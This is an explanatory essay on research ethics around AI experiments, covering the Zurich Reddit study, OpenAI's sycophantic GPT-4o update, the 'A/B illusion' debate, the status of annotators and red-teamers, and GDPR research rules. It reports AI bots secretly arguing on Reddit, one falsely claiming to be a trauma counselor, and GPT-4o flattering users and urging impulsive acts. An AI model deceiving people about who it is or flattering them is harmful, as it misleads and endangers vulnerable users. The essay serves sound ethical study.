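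Unlike Facebook's experiment, this one went before an ethics committee in advance. In April 2024 the researchers applied to a faculty committee at Zurich for a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. The application covered four studies, one of them in online forums, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with Reddit's rules, according to Research Live and Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

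The researchers did not follow the committee's advice on Reddit's rules. The advice was not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The moderators also complained that the researchers had planned to use arguments based on people's values, then switched to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

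It is unclear who was responsible for the study. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. But the researchers cited the university's approval number when they wrote to the moderators, and the moderators say the faculty's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The researchers were still describing the study as approved after its method had changed and when, according to the university, nobody involved worked there.

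The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes a post by Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit made legal demands. The researchers apologized and dropped the results, and the committee promised stricter review and consultation with online communities. Zurich's data protection commissioner was also concerned about the profiling of users, though she had not opened a formal investigation when she spoke to Swissinfo.

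The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that a committee should allow a study without consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the study. Participants should learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils.

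Hurst thought the AI's false claim to be a trauma counselor probably made the study too risky to approve. But Hurst admitted that a committee might not have foreseen the claim, since committees approve a plan and the AI wrote its comments later.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question more ethically. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer, explains in RNZ's *Research, ethics, and artificial intelligence* (2025) that OpenAI's researchers took existing threads from the forum, had a model write replies, and asked people to score these against human replies without knowing which was which. The researchers posted nothing on the forum, so no one there argued with a machine without knowing it.

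The two designs measure slightly different things, though. A scorer judges whether an argument looks persuasive, while a delta comes from the person whose opinion was at stake. The Zurich researchers could fairly say that OpenAI's method would not have answered their question. OpenAI's test also used the writing of forum members, who had not agreed to it either.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

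In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, on a small number of users. Problems arose when it released the update to everyone else.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks a new version of a model. It runs standard sets of questions and safety evaluations, and in-house experts talk to the model in what staff call "vibe checks". A small group of users then receives the new version in an A/B test. OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons of answers, and how they use the product.

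This update did well on the standard questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI gave more weight to the question and A/B test results than to the expert testers' concerns, and released the update.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. By then about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

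The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI judged the results by the same kind of user rating it had used in training. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI thinks such ratings can favor agreeable answers. A user who enjoys flattery will reward it both in training and in the test.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over concerns about model behavior even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let interested users opt in to an early "alpha" phase in some cases. Opting in would be closer to consent, but the alpha phase would supplement the ordinary A/B tests, which OpenAI planned to keep and improve.

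If an ethics board had reviewed this work as research, it would have examined the test on a small number of users but not the release to hundreds of millions, which would have counted as an ordinary business decision.

### Michelle Meyer's argument

Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics, thinks people worry about the wrong one of these two steps. In a 2015 newspaper article with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, Meyer argued that the outrage over Facebook and OkCupid rested on a moral illusion. Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, explains the argument further, using an employer who wants staff to save more for retirement. The employer wonders whether to add a line to the annual letter about the savings plan, telling employees what colleagues of their own age save. The argument runs roughly as follows:

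1. The employer may send everyone the usual letter without asking their permission.
2. The employer may also send everyone the new letter without asking, even on a hunch.
3. Nobody knows which letter works better.
4. If each letter goes to a random half of the staff, every employee gets a letter that the employer could properly have sent to all of them. Nobody has less say in the matter than before.
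5. The comparison can reveal which letter helps, and these same employees stand to benefit.

Anyone who accepts all this has no good reason to object to the test and should usually prefer it to guessing. Meyer calls objecting anyway the "A/B illusion".

Pearson, an education company, randomly gave schools one of three versions of its teaching software, two with different encouraging messages and one with none. People condemned the test when they heard about it. Nobody seems to have complained about the earlier software, which had no messages, and probably nobody would have complained if Pearson had added messages for everyone. Students without the messages attempted more problems, so adding them for everyone without a test might have made the software worse.

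Meyer defends only low-risk tests that study how a practice affects the people subject to it, and only when asking for consent would spoil the results rather than merely cause inconvenience. Meyer also favors independent review beforehand, including for companies, and telling participants afterwards. So the argument doesn't justify leaving companies to decide which experiments are harmless.

The GPT-4o update partly supports Meyer's argument, since the release to everyone affected far more people than the test. But it also shows a weakness in the last premise, because a company can learn from a comparison which version helps people only if it measures something close to help, and OpenAI measured what people liked.

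### Do people really object to experiments?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies that looked for the illusion in 5,873 participants, mostly members of the US public recruited online. Each participant read about one decision, which was to impose policy A on everyone, to impose policy B on everyone, or to run an experiment comparing the two. They then rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

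In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average and displaying them on posters scored 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two scored 2.74.

A later study tried seven subjects outside ordinary medical care. The table gives the percentage of participants who rated each decision as inappropriate.

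| Subject | A for everyone | B for everyone | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| Self-driving car design | 11.5 | 19.0 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 36.8 |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 16.7 |
| Reducing extreme poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 21.9 |

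The experiment's average rating was significantly lower in every topic except basic income. Healthcare providers disliked the medical experiments about as much as the public did.

Participants' comments also differed between experiments and policies. In the four studies whose comments Meyer and colleagues analyzed, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that people had not consented or been told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an imposed policy made that complaint, although nobody in those stories had consented either. Another 24% of those who read about an experiment objected to experimenting itself, for instance because it treated people like "guinea pigs".

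The stories used the word "experiment" for the comparison but never for the imposed policies, and Meyer and colleagues accept that the word may have put people off. If so, a company can make its test more acceptable just by calling it something else.

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) thought the figures had a simpler explanation, that people can object to an experiment because they object to one of its options, without disliking experiments themselves. Suppose a restaurant randomly serves its customers a dessert with either milk or peanuts. If 30% of customers can't have milk and a different 30% can't have peanuts, 60% will object to the experiment, though only 30% object to each dessert.

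The table fits this explanation well. In six of the seven rows, the objections to A and B add up to more than the objections to the experiment. In the poverty row, the totals are nearly equal. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how a single person would have rated both policies. The experiments scored 3.48, about the same as the 3.44 for the policy that person liked less. They also thought the hospital story was unfair to the experiment, because only in the experiment version does the director know of two ways to prevent deadly infections and withhold one of them from some patients.

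In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) addressed the statistical objection that opposition to an experiment could come from adding up different people's objections to the two policies it compares. They asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. On four of five topics, the experiment scored lower than each person's less-liked policy. Overall, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which is the pattern Meyer had described and which adding up different people's objections can't explain.

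The illusion seems to be real, but most people don't have it in this strict form. When Heck and colleagues asked people to rank the options, 44% put the experiment last and 37% put it first. None of their stories involved a chatbot or a social network, so it is hard to tell how many ChatGPT users would mind being in an A/B test.

### Deception, vulnerable users and power

Meyer's argument assumes that an organization could properly impose either of the two policies being tested on everyone. Many of the public scandals don't meet that condition. OkCupid could hardly have justified giving all its users false scores, and the Zurich researchers had no right to fill a forum with invented rape survivors. Dietvorst and colleagues make the same point about OkCupid and conclude that companies can avoid outrage by not testing objectionable policies.

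Facebook's case is harder because, although its feed had always hidden some posts, few users would accept a permanent policy of hiding their friends' good news. Meyer replies that Facebook had conflicting evidence about whether its feed was making people unhappy, and that ignoring the question would have been irresponsible. That is a good reason to study the feed, but it doesn't explain why Facebook couldn't tell the participants afterwards, and Meyer agrees that Facebook should have told them.

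Polonioli and colleagues describe a proposal by Benbunan-Fich to give deceptive tests their own name. "A/B testing" would refer only to changes in what users see on the screen, and "C/D experimentation" would refer to tests in which a company alters its code to deceive users. The distinction is useful, but companies would have to label their own tests as deceptive.

Mary L. Gray, a researcher who criticized the newspaper article on Twitter, remarked that experiments look worse to people who have been harmed by them. Meyer replies that an untested policy can hurt vulnerable people just as much as a test of it. In the notorious medical experiments, researchers used people who would never benefit from the results, whereas a company's users may benefit from a better product.

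This seems right but incomplete, because A/B tests usually report averages. The average effect can be close to zero even when a few people are seriously harmed, and the test may not detect that harm. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o episode that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Unlike a release to everyone, a test can at least leave out users who seem to be in crisis, if the company can identify them.

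The imbalance of power between companies and users raises another concern. The legal scholar Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to extract more money from their customers. Meyer answered that the argument excludes such tests, but this may exclude much of ordinary A/B testing. Polonioli and colleagues, for example, explain the method using a test meant to increase advertising revenue. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company ran a test to help its users or to earn more from them, and one test can do both. Meyer adds that a company that learns something important from a test but decides not to change its practice may have a duty to tell its users what it found.

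Advertising has since reached chatbots. In early 2026, OpenAI worked with Criteo, an advertising company, on a pilot for US users of the free version of ChatGPT, according to a Reuters report cited in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). "Pilot" means a limited or provisional project, and the word could apply whether or not OpenAI randomly assigned users to groups and compared them. If it did, the pilot was also an A/B test. Whether Meyer's argument could defend it would then depend on whether OpenAI wanted to learn how the ads affected users or only how much money the ads earned.

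## Annotators, raters and red-teamers: workers or research subjects?

Most people who label data, rank a model's answers or try to provoke harmful output are paid for it. But they also supply information, and researchers sometimes study them. They may be workers, research subjects or both, and each status brings different protections.

### Who does the work

Developers and academics hire many annotators, raters and red-teamers through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone can post small paid tasks. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) looked at how language-technology papers used crowdworkers. The workers evaluated text in 43% of the tasks, labeled existing data in 34%, and wrote something new in 23%. Red-teamers often both write the attacks and judge the model's replies.

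Pay varies widely. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites estimates that Mechanical Turk workers earn about $3 an hour on average. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Better-paid work isn't necessarily secure. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who took a job with Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. She had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She then wrote sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria without being told who the client was. The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was canceled.

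Red-teamers work under even more varied arrangements. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists company employees, outside vendors, crowdworkers and volunteers, including more than 2,000 people at a hacking conference in 2023. Some outside experts receive free access to models or a line on their résumé instead of money.

### Contract or consent

Labor law protects employees, partly by requiring employers to keep the workplace safe. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees usually have job security too, but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment or to speak publicly about it without breaching a non-disclosure agreement. Crowdworkers often have no employment contract. They rely for protection mainly on the platform's terms and the goodwill of whoever posts the task, who can reject finished work for unclear reasons.

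Unlike workers, research subjects have ethics review and informed consent. They can normally stop without penalty, but IRB review doesn't entitle them to sick pay or notice of dismissal. Payment doesn't settle which status applies because, as Shmueli and colleagues point out, researchers often pay their subjects.

Data protection law applies to personal data about both workers and research subjects. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers. According to a Reuters report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that workers must repeatedly submit identity documents and video of their faces. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints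 over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports a further allegation that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran during the work. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that as of early November regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

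### Information about a worker and information from a worker

Under the Common Rule, a human subject is someone "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, build their analysis on the word "about". On their reading, a crowdworker is a subject if the data that researchers analyze to reach their general findings are about that worker. A worker who only supplies data about something else is in effect an extra member of the research team.

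Many cases are easy to classify on this test. In one study, researchers asked crowdworkers to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, then analyzed how lying varied with age and gender. Those workers were research subjects because the researchers were studying their behavior. In another study, workers marked the parts of speech in sentences so that researchers could train a model to do the same. Those workers were not subjects, since the labels they produced were about grammar.

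The argument for treating the grammar labelers as colleagues relies on symmetry:

1. Researchers sometimes do such tasks themselves. One team paid crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justified a label, while another team did its own highlighting.
2. How we classify a task should depend on what it involves, not on who does it. So either the researcher and the crowdworker are both subjects, or neither is.
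3. A researcher who highlights passages isn't experimenting on themselves.
4. So the crowdworker who highlights passages isn't a subject either.

Kaushik and colleagues add that it would be absurd to treat people as research subjects merely because they provide information that researchers use. Members of any research team constantly give each other such information, so by that standard every biologist who works with colleagues would be a research subject.

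The argument is convincing when it doesn't matter who does the task. It is weaker when researchers want a particular kind of person, or a large sample of opinions, because they couldn't do that work themselves. It also doesn't address risk. A researcher who labels violent messages chose the topic and knows what is coming, while a crowdworker may not. Kaushik and colleagues accept that such workers need protection, but think it should come from employment and workplace-safety rules. That is sensible, but many crowdworkers fall outside employment law as well.

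### Labels that reveal the labeler

Shmueli and colleagues are less confident that anyone can separate the two kinds of information. Someone who classifies emotions in a text may reveal their own mood, and someone who decides what counts as hate speech may reveal their politics. Even for a grammar task, Mechanical Turk automatically gives the researcher each worker's completion time. The platform also gives every worker a permanent ID linked to their name and bank account, and Shmueli and colleagues consider this ID identifiable private information. If that is right, a researcher who stores these IDs has human subjects, whatever the task.

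Shmueli and colleagues call the question of whether crowdworkers are research subjects "a gray area". They warn that mandatory review for all crowdwork could have a chilling effect on university researchers and put them at a disadvantage against industry. Kaushik and colleagues describe the paper as suggesting that all crowdworkers are subjects, which overstates its position. The real disagreement is about subjective tasks, where a label gives information about the reader as well as the text.

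Ethics boards also disagree. Kaushik and colleagues quote a Whittier College policy that says interviews about things, products or policies may not count as human subjects research. Loyola University's policy counts any project that involves interacting with participants and will lead to a publication or public presentation. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board considered building crowdsourced language datasets "exempt from their oversight", even when the work included experiments on collection methods. Kaushik and colleagues, however, consider an experiment that randomly assigns workers to different collection methods one of the clearest examples of human subjects research. The word "exempt" may be causing confusion here, as it did in the Koko case. Shmueli and colleagues expect most crowdsourced language tasks to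 qualify for an exemption, but stress that researchers can't grant it to themselves.

### What AI papers disclose

Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 that used crowdworkers. Only 14 of them (2%) mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it, while 122 discussed payment.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt made a similar count at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, mostly for 2018 to 2021, and compared it with a count of psychology papers from 2021. The table shows how many papers that used crowdworkers disclosed an ethics review.

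| Venue | All papers with crowdworkers | Papers that studied the workers' behavior |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 10% (15 of 143) | 45% (10 of 22) |
| ICLR | 5% (6 of 128) | 0% (0 of 9) |
| Springer psychology journals | 72% (193 of 268) | 73% (186 of 254) |

The fields differ partly because nearly all the psychology papers studied behavior, while most of the AI papers used workers to evaluate something. But even the AI papers that studied behavior disclosed review less often than the psychology papers did. Some authors may have obtained a review without mentioning it, and others may have had no duty to seek one, so the figures don't show how many broke a rule.

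In 2021, NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions about pay and ethics review. The share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year, but the share that mentioned review barely moved, from 18% to 19%. Authors always know what they paid, but the question about review applies only if they think their project needed it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) quotes a later version of the checklist, which includes a question about risks to participants. Authors can answer "NA" only if their paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects, so those who used crowdworkers have to address the risks even if they think of the workers as staff.

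### Splitting one study into two

The distinction between "about" and "from" leaves a loophole, which Kaushik and colleagues explain in detail. Suppose a university team covered by the Common Rule pays crowdworkers to write questions and then analyzes how the workers' writing differs. The workers are subjects, so the team must go to its IRB, which can examine how it treats them. Dividing the work differently avoids this:

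1. One team pays the same workers to write the same questions, but uses them only to train a model. It analyzes nothing about the workers, so it has no human subjects.
2. The team replaces the workers' IDs with arbitrary numbers and releases the dataset.
3. Another team downloads the dataset and compares the workers by number. It has never dealt with them and can't identify them, so it has no human subjects either.

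Nothing changes for the workers, and researchers can learn the same things about them, but no board has to review how the workers were treated. This can happen even when nobody intends to avoid review, because machine-learning researchers often release data for purposes they haven't thought of yet. Kaushik and colleagues give an example from 2019, in which researchers used datasets that others had released to train models to recognize which worker had written a given text.

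Their first remedy is to add the word "releases" to the Common Rule's definition, which covers a researcher who obtains information from people and "uses, studies, or analyzes" it. The team that collects the data would then need approval if others could use the dataset to answer questions about the workers. But a single team could still avoid review by dividing its work into two projects and releasing nothing. Also, almost any dataset with worker ID numbers can answer some question about the workers. Teams might delete the ID numbers to avoid review, and then nobody could check whether a model had merely learned the habits of a few prolific annotators.

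To cover teams that release nothing, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that review boards assess related projects as a single portfolio. Researchers would have to say in advance what questions they might ask, but in machine learning they often form their questions after collecting the data. The proposal therefore depends on researchers going back to the board when their questions change.

Neither remedy would apply to a company outside the Common Rule. In 2022 the AI developer Anthropic published a dataset of crowdworkers' attacks on its models, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Each transcript includes an anonymous number for the worker, "to allow for additional analysis". The ethics review was "informal, internal". Anthropic warned workers about the content and told them that it might release unattributed transcripts for research,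 so they knew more than the loophole requires. Still, anyone can use the numbers to study how far particular workers were willing to go, and Kaushik and colleagues worry about this kind of inference in a similar dataset.

### Preference ratings

Developers often train chatbots by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then train a second model to predict these choices, and use its predictions to reward the chatbot. A rater's choice is information about the answers or about the rater, depending on how the developer uses it.

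| Use of the ratings | Are the data about the rater? |
|---|---|
| Finding out which answer has fewer factual errors | No; a researcher could check the facts instead |
| Training a chatbot to give answers that people like | Arguable |
| Comparing the choices of older and younger raters | Yes |
| Dropping raters who work too carelessly | Yes, but only to manage the work, not to learn about people in general |

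The second use is the common one. Kaushik and colleagues would probably call the rater part of the team, because the developer wants a better chatbot and researchers can rate answers too. But Shmueli and colleagues quote University of Washington guidance that asking people what they think about something usually yields information about them. A developer who collects thousands of ratings also wants to know what people in general prefer, which researchers couldn't find out by rating the answers themselves.

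The symmetry argument seems to give the right result as long as the developer treats raters as interchangeable. Once someone analyzes which raters preferred what, the raters are research subjects, even if their ratings have been in a training dataset for years. If that person downloads the dataset without names, the case is the same as the split study. The mood scores in the warmer-chatbot experiment are an easier case, because users who rate their own mood are giving information about themselves.

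### Evidence of psychological harm

Researchers have more evidence about content moderators, who remove disturbing posts from social media, than about red-teamers. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, cite a survey of 188 moderators in which those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. They think red-teaming carries an additional risk because people have to play a racist or an abuser instead of just reading what one wrote. Red-teamers in earlier interviews described nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt, even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

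Anthropic's 2022 project had more encouraging results. Workers who reviewed the attack transcripts rated how "upset" the task made them at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. But this average came from 49 responses by 15 people, who belonged to a selected group of freelancers who earned at least $20 an hour and could skip transcripts they disliked. The researchers sent out the survey by hand in a chat channel, and responses were sporadic. The survey did not cover the people who wrote the attacks.

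According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI's account of its external red-teaming recognizes the need for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. It is hard to tell how consistently companies provide them. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), Zhang, Milton and colleagues, including staff at OpenAI and Microsoft, note that non-disclosure agreements often hide red-teaming from researchers.

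For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content, 16 of them in industry. Some wrote explicit warnings, while others kept them vague because they feared that a clear warning would bias the answers or put workers off. One worker told a designer that the material had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. Another designer let workers quit at any time, but without pay. All the academics said their ethics boards had declared their studies exempt. One industry designer's company had guidelines on informing workers but no penalty for breaking them. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), based on sessions with designers, workers and platform staff, found that the three groups expect different things from a warning.

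### When researchers measure the distress

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied red-teamers as research subjects. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of universities in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT express this prejudice and succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

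Participants' self-rated distress rose by about one standard deviation from before the task to after it, a large effect. Their opinion of their own group fell, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five people had reactions that worried the researchers, including shame and a pounding heart. Yet 14 said the session was too short. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from red-teaming itself. It may also understate the risk to an ordinary workforce, because the researchers excluded applicants with certain trauma symptoms.

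An IRB approved the study. Participants learned about the offensive content before they enrolled and could leave early with full pay. Researchers trained in counseling watched for signs of distress. The distress scores are about the participants, so the participants were human subjects on any reading of the rule.

Without the questionnaires and interviews, the same 45 minutes could have been an ordinary red-teaming job. The insults would have been just as unpleasant, but a company could have said that the transcripts came from the workers but were about the chatbot. That argument would be weaker here than for grammar labels, because the researchers chose these people for their experience of prejudice and several of them based their attacks on it. For a general red-team, though, measuring the harm may be what turns workers into research subjects. Companies also have a financial reason not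 to measure it, because severe findings could increase an employer's legal liability, as Gillespie and colleagues point out.

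## When AI work counts as "scientific research" under data-protection law

The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not the work using it counts as research, but it relaxes some of its requirements for scientific research. The Common Rule, by contrast, adds duties when work counts as research, which gives a company a reason to describe an experiment on its users as product testing.

A company might therefore be tempted to call the same experiment "improving the service" in the United States and "scientific research" in Europe. Both descriptions could be correct, but a European regulator who saw the American planning documents would probably ask why only the European ones called the experiment scientific research.

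### What research status allows

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its interpretation of the research provisions is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which it adopted for public consultation on 15 April. An organization that uses personal data for scientific research gains several kinds of flexibility:

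- It can reuse data that it collected for something else. It would normally have to test whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, but the GDPR presumes that research is.
- It can keep data for longer, even after it has fulfilled the original purpose.
- It can ask people for "broad consent" to an area of research if it doesn't yet know exactly what it will study.
- If it got the data from someone other than the people concerned, it can sometimes skip notifying them, for instance because this would take disproportionate effort.
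- It can refuse to erase a person's data if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it.
- It can reject a person's objection if the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

The EDPB's *Scientific research* (2026), a short factsheet, illustrates some of these. An institute that collected social media data to study how people write in a dialect later wants to use the data to develop an app for research on improving their spelling. It can do this without running a compatibility test. Another institute is studying the history of a piece of open-source software. It can refuse a developer's request to remove an old first name from the records, because changing the history would undermine the study.

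The flexibility comes with conditions. In the factsheet's example of broad consent, a network of hospitals pools patient data for studies it cannot yet describe. To compensate, an ethics committee reviews each new project and the consent expires after five years.

An organization doing research must also still meet two basic requirements. First, it needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, which the next section covers. The EDPB accepts that research can be a legitimate interest even if it is commercial, and that genuine research often carries significant weight against the interests of the people whose data it uses. Second, the organization needs the safeguards in Article 89 of the GDPR. It must use anonymous data if it can do the research without identifying people, and otherwise replace names with codes where possible. Riskier projects may also need independent ethics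 oversight, a secure computing environment, or other safeguards.

The GDPR's exceptions from notifying people mostly apply to data from another source. A chatbot company gets messages directly from its users, so it has to tell them before it uses their chats for research. Users also discuss their illnesses, religion and sex lives with chatbots. The GDPR has stricter rules for such data, and even a company that calls its project research usually needs either explicit consent or a specific law that allows the research.

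### Six signs of genuine science

The articles of the GDPR do not define scientific research. Recital 159, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Read alone, it could cover most of what an AI company does. The EDPB answers that nobody may stretch the term "beyond its common meaning", and that the research must be genuinely scientific. It offers six factors for deciding:

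1. **Method.** The team works systematically, for example from a research plan with a hypothesis. Exploratory research can have a stated objective instead.
2. **Ethics.** The team follows the ethical standards of its field, including respect for people's autonomy, the concept of consent to participate, and oversight.
3. **Verifiability.** Other people can criticize the methods, data and conclusions, normally through peer review. The team shares its results at some point, but can protect trade secrets.
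4. **Independence.** The researchers are free to choose their questions and methods and to publish what they find. They have relevant qualifications or experience, or work under someone who does.
5. **Objective.** The research aims to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. It can also serve commercial interests.
6. **Contribution.** The research could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

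If a project meets all six factors, the EDPB presumes that it is scientific research. If any are missing, the organization must justify, and be able to demonstrate, why the project should still count. Meeting more factors improves a project's chances, but the EDPB sets no minimum.

The organization has to be able to prove its purpose in either case. This is easier for a team that can show the regulator a research plan, an ethics approval and a peer-reviewed paper. A team without these usual signs of science can still argue that its work is scientific.

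Independence is probably the hardest factor for a company's product team to satisfy. The EDPB says it makes no difference whether the researchers work for a university or a business. But product managers often choose the question, and someone else in the company decides whether to publish the answer. A team that can publish only flattering results doesn't have the freedom the EDPB describes.

Under the GDPR, poor ethics counts against treating a project as research, since research status brings privileges that the law can withhold from unethical work. An unethical experiment can still be research under the Common Rule, which supervises research and has to cover such experiments so that review boards can stop them.

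### A start-up and a retailer

The EDPB applies its factors to invented cases. In one, a generative-AI start-up called GSPM AI wants to study bias in AI models. It forms a joint research group with a university faculty and seeks funding from a foundation that requires established scientific methods, ethics review and public results. The university's ethics board reviews the project, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as scientific research, even though the start-up may use the results commercially.

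In another example, a retailer analyzes its online customers to see what they buy, how often they visit and how many return. Its marketing experts do this to inform their own strategy and do not share the results. The EDPB finds none of the six factors present and concludes that this is not scientific research.

Both cases are easy because the start-up has nearly every outward sign of science a company could have, and the retailer has none. Much AI development falls between them. For example, an in-house team might have doctorates and a careful method, and release a technical report but keep its data secret. The start-up example is also about studying bias in models, so it doesn't establish that training the company's next commercial model on personal data would count as scientific research.

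A company's work can count as scientific research without a university's involvement. In another EDPB example, a pharmaceutical company hires qualified researchers to run a clinical trial of its own drug. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and a journal publishes the results. The EDPB treats the trial as scientific research because of how the company conducts it and what it hopes to learn. An AI company could organize a study in the same way, but an ordinary A/B test looks different from such a study.

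### Would publishing the warmer-chatbot results help?

Suppose a company wants its two-week warmer-chatbot experiment to count as scientific research under the GDPR. It might have kept the results to itself, published them afterwards, or planned a proper study from the start, with qualified psychologists, outside ethics review, participants who agreed to take part, and a promise to publish the results whatever they showed.

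| Factor | Kept internal | Published afterwards | Planned as a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Probably met | Probably met | Met |
| Ethics | Not met; no consent or review | Not met | Met |
| Verifiability | Not met | Met if others can check the work | Met |
| Independence | Doubtful | Doubtful | Met |
| Objective | Mainly a better product | Arguable | Met |
| Contribution | Possible, but nobody outside would know | Probably met | Met |

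Unlike the retailer's case, the internal version has a hypothesis and a controlled comparison. But the company would struggle to explain how findings it keeps secret contribute to society's general knowledge.

Publication makes research easier to verify and is some evidence about the company's objective. It can't make up for a missing ethics review, which has to take place before the experiment. Facebook's emotional contagion study, which predates the GDPR, was published in a leading journal, but the experiment itself had no ethics review beforehand.

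The EU's incentive to publish is therefore roughly the reverse of the one in the US. Facebook got into trouble partly because it published, and a company in Maryland could worry that a scientific article would prove it had done research. In the EU, the same article would support the company's claim to more lenient treatment.

Even in the planned study, it would be unclear whether the last step, in which the company fine-tunes its model on the chats and releases it to everyone, counts as scientific research. The company can use the finding that warmth improves mood, just as GSPM AI can use its results. But fine-tuning uses the chats themselves again, and each use of personal data has its own purpose. Fine-tuning a product for release looks more like business than science, although the company could point to the words "technological development" in recital 159.

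The company could also use an argument from SACHRP, the US advisory committee, that training a model for use on future people is research. SACHRP wanted more oversight of AI, but in Europe its argument would help a company reduce the oversight it faces.

The consultation on the guidelines ran until 25 June (EDPB, 2026). The EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version since, so the factors could still change.

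### The Commission's proposed definition

The EU may soon add its own definition of scientific research to the GDPR. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed one as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital legislation. The definition, which Wyber (2026) quotes in full in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, covers "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to contribute to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also further a commercial interest.

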